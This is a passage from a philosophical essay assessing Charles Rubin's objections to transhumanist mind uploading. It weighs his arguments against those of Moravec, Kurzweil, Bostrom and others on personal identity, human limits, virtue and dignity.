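Rubin's argument seems to confuse becoming a different kind of person with becoming a different person. Philosophers who ask about identity usually mean numerical identity, which is being the same individual despite any changes. The woman of 45 in Rubin's example may have little in common with the girl of 16, but she is that girl, grown up, and still has her scars and perhaps her debts. The example therefore shows a person surviving the kind of change that Rubin thought might end one. Defenders of enhancement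 make the same mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Identity and Transhumanism* (2005), which answers Leon Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, not Rubin, says that people change their personal identities "all the time", for example when students meet ideas that permanently alter them. That is true of their characters, but it gives no reason to think that a scanned student would survive.

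Most people do not share Rubin's sense that the body is central. Strohminger (2014), in a review of earlier experiments, reports that people mostly tie identity to the mind. Young children care more about changes in behaviour than about physical changes, and they think a brain transplant changes who someone is only after they learn what the brain does. But this gives Moravec little support, because children who imagined a hamster in a duplicating machine expected the machine to copy its body but not its memories.

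Part of the objection still holds. If Ann's longings depend on hormones and hunger, a program that leaves these out will not have her longings. Kurzweil's imagined scan therefore records the endocrine system as well as the brain. But Moravec wanted to escape the body's insistent drives, and he can't do that and keep the character they produced.

In his next objection, Rubin compares the uploaded self to an adult looking back on infancy. The machine would think far faster than Ann, never need to forget, and have senses that no human has. Its connection to her would be as weak as her own connection to a baby in a photograph, whom she knows to be herself only because others have told her so.

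The comparison works against Rubin in two ways. Babies survive into adulthood and usually benefit from growing up, even though they could not have imagined adult life and won't remember infancy. And a machine that forgets nothing would remember being Ann much better than Ann remembers being two. But the analogy also leaves out a difference that favours Rubin. Ann has a marriage and unfinished work to lose, which a baby does not, and a successor who remembered them perfectly might no longer care about them. At Moravec's thousandfold speed, the 29 years between 16 and 45 would pass in under eleven days. Ann might experience this as a normal length of time, but every fortnight her husband would find her changed by decades of experience and have to get to know her again.

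Rubin takes the third objection from Moravec's own *Mind Children*, which calls uploading only a "temporary defense" against the worst of personal death. Moravec says uploaded minds will have to discard parts of themselves to keep up with evolving competitors. They will "die bit by bit" until each is "a completely changed being" whose old memories and interests survive, at best, in an archive. Rubin asks whom "we" and "us" refer to in such a future.

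This was no slip of Moravec's pen. Elsewhere in the book Moravec wrote that a mind seeking immortality must "adapt constantly from the inside".

In his 1986 essay, Moravec had already said that an immortal "cannot hope to survive unchanged", and that in the long run it makes no difference whether uploaded people or robots carry the human heritage forward. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) told a discussion list that he "especially liked" this section of the essay. It also contains the nearest thing to an answer to Rubin, which is Moravec's claim that "we are already immortal" because genes and culture pass from one generation to the next. But "we" here means a lineage, whereas the patient on the operating table hoped to survive as an individual.

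Rubin was therefore right that the pronoun changes its meaning. But changing slowly, even completely, is different from dying on the operating table. Ann might live for many centuries as recognisably herself before competition changed her completely, and most people would count that as a benefit. Given his admission, Moravec is offering a very long life rather than immortality.

### Whether identity is what matters

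Parfit's view suggests that both men overestimated the importance of identity. Weir illustrates the argument with two cases. Suppose that the clinic destroys Ann's brain and runs her program on one computer. If survival consists in psychological links, the program is Ann. Now suppose that the clinic runs the program on two computers. The two programs can't both be Ann, because they are distinct from each other, and there is no reason to identify her with one rather than the other, so it seems that neither is Ann. But it would be absurd if Ann survived when one computer was switched on and died when a second was switched on too. Each program has the same psychological links to Ann in both cases, so those links, not identity, must be what she has reason to care about.

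Parfit thought this concern should be weaker than the concern people usually have for their own future, and should fade as the links weaken. Chalmers was more hopeful about people who die before anyone uploads them. He told Zimmer that each waking is a bit like the start of a new person, and that if this is good enough for ordinary survival, a reconstructed mind is good enough too. The Roman poet Lucretius held a view like Rubin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes his view that any feeling left in a mind torn from its body "is nothing to us", because we exist only through the union of the two.

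If Parfit is right, Moravec does not have to prove that the program is Ann, only that enough of her psychology continues in it. But the same view gives Ann less and less reason to care about her successors as they discard her memories and interests, and almost none once the change is complete. Weir goes further, arguing that transhumanists in general rely on conflicting views of identity. They want to become posthuman because they value their own survival, which he thinks makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact, yet they believe it possible because they think identity is only a pattern. He probably overstates the conflict, since people who stop believing in souls still reasonably want to wake up tomorrow.

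In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), which is not a reply to Rubin, Bostrom granted that a radically different posthuman might not be the same person as the human it came from. But he wrote that preserving identity "is not everything". People value things other than themselves, they might be content if some parts of themselves flourish, and they might prefer future people to be posthuman if those people would have better lives. He still argued that painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with six billion similar people would be wrong, because it would mean six billion involuntary deaths.

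He also thought that many enhancements would preserve identity. Education transforms a mind without ending it, and adding capacities is less dangerous than removing them, provided that a person's most important memories, activities and feelings remain. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to make additions of this kind, using layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, until they have millions of times the computing power they were born with. The plan doesn't require Ann to lose any memories. But if her original mind becomes a millionth of the whole, it may have very little influence on what the whole does.

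### Rubin's rejoinder and the dilemma

In his 2008 chapter, Rubin answered Bostrom and the movement's FAQ. The FAQ says that it matters little whether a conscious mind runs on a chip or in a brain, then raises the question of which of several copies would be you. Rubin replied that such questions "do not arise with human beings", and that a world in which they did would have changed what a self is and the morality that depends on selves. If Ann's copies disagree, for instance, someone must decide which copy is married and which made her promises.

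Rubin was not quite right that human beings never raise the question. Moravec describes patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Some who read the word "brush" could not find the brush with the left hand, and sometimes the right hand reached across to guide it. Human selves are less unified than Rubin implied. Still, no split-brain patient has gone on to lead two separate lives, and the practical problem of copies would be new. That problem is more a reason to forbid or regulate copying than a reason to think that a single, gradual upload would kill anyone.

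Rubin also objected that materialism leaves no lasting "I" to choose enhancement or to benefit from it. But if that were true, nobody would have a reason to save for a pension or look after their health, and it would weaken Rubin's own defence of human life as well as Moravec's forecast.

Rubin's better argument is a dilemma, though he never stated it in quite this form. If the successor is not Ann, the promise of immortality fails, and she has died so that someone else can enjoy the future. If the successor is Ann, its life must connect with hers through its memories, the people it loves and what it is still trying to do. Anyone who wants uploading as an escape from death has to accept this. Bostrom can avoid it only by giving a different reason for wanting posthumans, as parents have reasons for wanting children who will outlive them.

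The second half of the dilemma rules out much of what Moravec looked forward to, including individuals trading memories until they merge into communal minds. An upload that kept its attachments and changed slowly might satisfy it. But then Rubin could no longer say that humans would be unable to understand the successor's life, or that nobody would be there to enjoy what the extinctionists promise. Those conclusions depend on the complete break between human and machine that he drew from Moravec's distant future, and Ann's hundredth operation need not produce such a break.

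## Whether a good life depends on human limits

Rubin denied that anyone had good reason to want the life that would follow uploading, even if uploading worked and the person survived it. He held that people cannot judge a posthuman world to be better than their own, because the only standards they have are human. He also held that love, courage and charity are inseparable from human limits (a vulnerable body, unsatisfied desire, ageing and death). These claims are hard to combine, because if people know nothing about posthuman life, they do not know that it would lack courage or love.

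### The lemur

In 2003 Rubin asked readers of The New Atlantis to think of a large-eyed lemur, which he took to be a distant human ancestor. It could hardly have imagined a good human life, and in the modern world it would feel only fear and confusion. Yet people probably have more in common with the lemur than with the machines Moravec described. Even the wishes that make robot life attractive, such as perfect health and unlimited satisfaction, come from biological limits that the robots would not have.

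This does not show that the posthuman world would be worse. Most people think a human life is richer than a lemur's, and the lemur's failure to see this is not evidence for or against it. But the lemur had no reason to want human descendants or to agree that its kind should give way to ours.

Rubin's warning that advanced benevolence may look like malevolence has the same limitation. In his 2008 chapter, he gave the example of someone who refuses money to a beggar because the beggar would spend it on drugs. The refusal may be kind, though the beggar may not see it that way. His larger example was Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which benevolent aliens guide humanity to its next stage of evolution, and the Earth and the last humans perish as a result. People who meet such a superior power cannot tell whether it means them well, but their alarm does not prove that it means them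 harm.

If human standards do not apply to posthuman life, we cannot use them to condemn it or to praise it. Rubin mostly saw this. He wrote in 2003 that there was "no reason to assume" the posthuman world would be morally superior, and in 2008 he conceded that he could not prove it would be a bad deal even for unmodified humans. But he also warned that people who pursue such visions may "end up worse off than we are now". He is entitled to give that warning about the people who would give something up, since their losses are human losses, but not about the machines.

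That leaves Rubin with an argument about the burden of proof. Someone asked to exchange a life they know for one that nobody can describe may reasonably refuse. This is persuasive for a person whose life is going well, but much less so for someone dying at forty. Rubin allowed that people might have some reason to seek the end of the human world if it were evil on balance, so his argument depends on the judgement that human life is good on the whole.

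Transhumanists had strengthened Rubin's case by stressing how strange the future would be. Kurzweil compared the gap between posthumans and people to that between people and bacteria. In an essay on dignity republished in The New Atlantis (2008), Rubin concluded that people must take the posthuman good "more or less on faith". Bostrom had remarked that Christians face a similar puzzle about heaven, because a purified soul might no longer be the same person. Rubin answered that biblical religion at least calls for acts of self-discipline that people can understand along the way. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) similarly concluded that posthumanity is an unintelligible concept with no moral force, and argued that the debate on human enhancement should do without it.

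But the gap may not be so wide. Rubin's notes cite Vernor Vinge, who is usually credited with the idea of a technological "singularity" beyond which prediction fails. Vinge thought a posthuman world might well make sense to "a broad-minded human with enough time and desire to learn". Rubin replied that mortals have too little time and memory for this. If so, some people have a reason to want more of both.

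### Small steps

Bostrom thought people could approach posthuman values gradually. People may already hold some of these values but only partly understand them, much as a child who likes nursery rhymes does not yet know what poetry can do. The lemur comparison leaves out the possibility of gradual change. A great many generations separate the lemur from us, and probably no parent among them found its own offspring incomprehensible.

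Rubin replied that the logic of transhumanism puts "relentless pressure" on such moderate proposals. Bostrom also wanted to explore "hitherto inaccessible realms of value", and nobody can choose a life because it is worthwhile by a standard they cannot yet grasp. The objection is strongest when a step changes the person who has to judge it. David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, wanted to re-engineer the brain so that people would be happy all the time. They would come to regard earlier human psychology as a kind of mental illness. They would no doubt approve of the change, but their approval would be poor evidence because the same engineering would have produced it. Small steps are a good guide only when people can compare life before and after, and go back if they prefer what they had, but competition could prevent them from going back.

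Something like the gradual change Bostrom had in mind has already happened. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) points out that people now read, live in cities and live three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. A hunter-gatherer might already think them posthuman, yet they have not become base or lost their moral status. Rubin had in effect answered this in 2003, writing that our ancestors' moral lives still make sense to us because bodies, suffering, birth and death have not changed. Bostrom's example shows that people can gain a great deal of power without losing what they value. But none of the changes he lists abolished death or let people rewrite their own desires, so his example supports longer lives and better memories more than bush robots.

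### Courage, charity and the pious carter

In 2003 Rubin asserted in one sentence that the virtues depend on finitude. He argued for this more fully in his 2008 chapter, in reply to the movement's FAQ. According to the FAQ, the value of being human lies in the raw material for being "humane", such as compassion, a sense of humour, curiosity and the wish to be a better person. If so, these qualities could outlast the human form. Rubin replied that they are good because of the kind of beings people are. In his view, compassion matters because people live in separate bodies that can suffer, and the wish to be better is admirable because people have to fight their own passions to fulfil it and "can't just buy upgrades".

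Rubin is probably right that these qualities came from human limits, but they may not need all of those limits. Courage requires something to lose, but it doesn't have to be one's life. An uploaded mind with backups could still risk losing a friend or centuries of work. Rubin himself expected the robots to fight one another, and they would have some use for courage if they did. Charity requires someone in need, but nobody thinks we should keep people hungry so that others can feed them. Love is a harder case, because part of what a parent feels comes from the child's helplessness, and part of what a couple give each other is time that neither can get back. But two people who expected to live for a thousand years could still lose each other, and the loss would be greater because they had expected so much more time together.

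A being that nothing could hurt, resist or refuse might not need any of these virtues. That is a good argument against wanting unlimited power, but a weak one against living to 300.

Rubin's best-known illustration supports this narrower conclusion. In a classic Jewish story, a pious carter dies and God grants his wish to go on being a carter in the World to Come. Rubin used the story to show that people have problems other than failing bodies and aspirations other than better minds. The extinctionists, he wrote, foresee at best a world that people like themselves would enjoy, which is "a narrow vision of the human good". This is a fair complaint about Moravec, who offered little to people whose ambition is to do ordinary work well. But the carter's reward is to keep his work when he no longer has to die. The story therefore shows that people value more than intelligence, but not that what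 they value depends on death.

The philosopher John Messerly (2016) summarised Rubin's essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank friendly to transhumanism. His *Summary of Charles T. Rubin’s, “Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature”* reduces the essay to the advice that people should reject transhumanist ideals and accept their finitude, and adds no criticism. A reader who commented below the summary called Rubin "Panglossian", meaning too ready to believe that all is for the best. The reader wrote that comfortable people in industrial countries find it easy to praise the human condition, but that those stricken by disease or poverty find such praise harder to accept. The reader also argued that the same traits cause gross inequality and produce progress, so people cannot keep one without the other unless they change.

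In the 2003 essay, Rubin criticised the extinctionists for ignoring hardships that a "truly human" progress could relieve. But he then has to say which limits people should overcome and which they should keep. He suggested an answer in *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, his 2006 review for The New Atlantis. One of the books under review was by Michael Chorost, who lost his hearing at 36 and received a cochlear implant, a device that sends signals directly to the auditory nerve. Chorost was pleased that his hearing was closer to other people's, and did not complain that he could not hear the pitches dogs hear. Rubin inferred that people who want cures already accept a norm of health, and that the same norm could give them a reason to refuse enhancements. This argument works fairly well for hearing but badly for ageing, which is normal in everyone and is also the main reason people fall ill late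 in life. By this standard, a doctor may treat dementia in an 80-year-old but perhaps not the ageing that caused it.

### Dignity and the dispute over Kolnai

Critics of enhancement often say that it would destroy human dignity. In a 2005 paper that does not mention Rubin, Bostrom replied to Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and others whom he called bioconservatives, a label that transhumanists mostly apply to people who oppose using technology to alter human nature. He distinguished dignity as moral status, a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in different degrees. He argued that posthumans could have both, because dignity depends on "what we are and what we have the potential to become", not on ancestry. Fukuyama feared that new kinds of people would deprive others of equal standing. Bostrom replied that Western societies had extended full moral status to men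 without property, women and non-white people without having to lower anyone else's status.

Rubin objected in his 2008 essay on dignity that this view encourages "a contemptuous attitude toward what we actually are". He cited Bostrom's list of nature's poisoned gifts, which runs from cancer to racism. The objection is unfair, because Bostrom held that human and posthuman dignity are compatible, and wanting to cure cancer does not show contempt for people who have it. Rubin himself placed human dignity between beast and god, as Aristotle did, and thought it consists in giving people what is due to them. He held that everyone has dignity by birth but some people earn more regard than others. For example, he thought quiet benefactors deserve more than people who parade disgraceful secrets on television. He would tolerate a man who calls himself Cat Man and has used tattoos and surgery to look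 like a cat, but would not feel obliged to respect him for it. Rubin's account offers considerable guidance on how to treat people, but no clear reason why a posthuman living among others could not also give them their due.

The two men then argued directly, in a volume for the President's Council on Bioethics. Bostrom (2008), in *Dignity and Enhancement*, took his idea of dignity as a quality from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated it with composure, restraint, distance and quiet self-possession, and found it in cats, elephants and landscapes as well as people. Bostrom argued that better self-control or concentration could increase a person's dignity, but that a much greater capacity for compassion might upset their composure. He thought there might be "more distance to rise than to fall" for people who watch television for four or five hours a day and have never had an original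 idea.

Bostrom then imagined a "Plastic World" where technology has reached its limits. Its inhabitants have complete power over their own bodies and moods. They can also make a redwood forest vanish, build an exact copy elsewhere and fill it with dragons. Once they have dealt with "loud" values such as health and the relief of suffering, they can attend to "quiet" ones, such as the dignity of a redwood or even of a melting snowman. They would choose to respect these values and limit their own actions, and so would have "a dignity of the strong".

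In a commentary later published in The New Atlantis, Rubin replied that Kolnai would have hated this world. Kolnai, a Catholic convert and opponent of utopias, thought that dignity involves enduring what one has not chosen, and that the core of "Un-dignity" is refusing to bear the tension between how things are and how they ought to be. Rubin concluded that beings who can remake everything have nothing to endure and so cannot have dignity. He also did not expect them to limit themselves. George Orwell had asked why H. G. Wells's men of the future would stay strong when machines did all the work, and predicted "little fat men" instead. Rubin thought dignity would become as rare in Plastic World as physical excellence is in a mechanised society, and that its inhabitants might stage "dignity games" for an audience.

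Rubin was probably right about Kolnai's politics, but he was careless with Bostrom's essay. He complained that Bostrom failed to confront Kolnai's warnings, yet Bostrom quotes the passage on Un-dignity at length and asks whether dignity would still have a role in a perfected world. In a note, Bostrom adds that Kolnai did not consider a sustained effort at reform undignified. Rubin also thought that Bostrom's rationalist with "no convictions but only a fluid network of revisable beliefs" was a posthuman. That passage is about a tension in present-day culture, and Bostrom suggests that such a person has surrendered some of her autonomy. Bostrom also says that the inhabitants of Plastic World would still want love, respect and exclusive bonds, which depend on other people's choices. They would therefore not get everything they wanted, and those whose love was not returned would still have something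 to endure, despite their power over their surroundings.

Rubin's doubt about self-imposed limits is harder to answer. People admire monks and marathon runners for choosing hardship, but a runner cannot switch off fatigue at the twentieth mile, and a monk cannot delete the desire that tempts him. Someone who could do either would need no strength of will to keep going, and could abandon the effort just as easily. Perhaps they could make themselves unable to change their minds, but they would then have given up some of their power over themselves. According to The New Atlantis, Bostrom declined an offer to respond.

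### Whether Rubin had an alternative

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil appears to have answered the 2003 essay. Rubin's direct critics were usually responding to his later writing, and several wanted to know what he supported.

Joel Garreau, a Washington Post reporter, raised the question in a 2006 letter to The New Atlantis, after Rubin's *The Rhetoric of Extinction* criticised his book *Radical Evolution*. The book describes a "Heaven" in which technology removes human limits, a "Hell" in which it destroys life, and a "Prevail" scenario in which human nature keeps improving without coming under technology's control. Garreau objected that Rubin had grouped him with the advocates of Heaven. He challenged Rubin to describe a future that an open-minded person might want, and doubted that "yelling 'extinction'" would be enough.

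Rubin defended what the novelist William Dean Howells called "poor Real Life", in which people love, form families, fight and get by, rather than offer a rival grand vision. He hoped for a world where our descendants could still make most of our mistakes, while conditions that prevent "a fully human life" became less severe. This is a real answer, because someone who thinks ordinary life is good doesn't need to promise anything more glorious. But Garreau could fairly have asked which conditions Rubin had in mind, and whether they included growing old.

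Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned the critics' choice of opponents. In a comment on the journal's blog, *Futurisms*, he challenged its contributors to name one bioconservative paper that engaged with advanced transhumanist writing, by which he meant work by Bostrom, Hanson, Max More or himself, and specifically not Kurzweil. They cited Rubin's 2008 chapter, which discusses More, Bostrom and Pearce, and his commentary on Bostrom. These met the challenge, which would have been harder to meet with the 2003 essay alone. The contributors also defended writing about Kurzweil, arguing that he had far more readers than the others.

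Yudkowsky was commenting on a post about Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger who had dismissed the critics as religious. Anissimov was more receptive another time. The New Atlantis reports that he described a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited "an important essay by Professor Rubin" with prompting him. The journal did not identify the problem or the essay. A reader who looked the essay up took it to be a warning about transhumanism as a mass movement. That description fits Rubin's 2008 chapter better than his 2003 essay.

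Munkittrick (2010) repeated Garreau's complaint more bluntly in *New Atlantis’ Response to Hughes’ Problems of Transhumanism*, after Rubin wrote a blog post about an essay on democracy by James Hughes, a leading transhumanist. He accused Rubin of making Hughes sound tempted by despotism when Hughes had rejected it. He also said he knew what the writers at *Futurisms* stood against but not what they stood for, and asked them for "some meat". Adam Keiper replied that the blog existed to monitor and criticise transhumanism, and that its writers were not chefs but "more like the food critics who want to help you find a better restaurant". That is a reasonable defence of a blog, but critics still need some idea of what is good. Rubin had set one out in his essay on dignity two years earlier, so the charge that he stood for nothing was mistaken.

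The historian Nathaniel Comfort, who is no transhumanist, pressed a similar point in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man*, his review of Rubin's book *Eclipse of Man* (2014) for Issues in Science and Technology. The book recommends modesty, by which Rubin meant improving human life while remaining human. Comfort called this too subjective to restrain anyone, and asked, "Scale back to where?" He preferred humility about what scientists know. In 1910 Mendelian genetics seemed to explain heredity completely, and people used it to justify sterilising others. Biologists have since found that genes work in networks so complex that a gene is hard to define. Comfort concluded that people who tried to direct their own evolution would almost surely make a mess of it. He also took Rubin to believe that human choices have stakes only because humans are finite, but the book's editor protested that Rubin had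 made no such argument.

Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that this kind of humility avoids the moral question. Even if people always overestimate their powers, those powers are growing, and someone must decide how to use them. In 2003 he had refused to rely on technical obstacles for much the same reason, and he was right both times. But Comfort's question remained unanswered. A couple deciding whether to alter an embryo, or a patient offered a drug that slows ageing, could accept everything Rubin said about modesty and still not know whether to go ahead.
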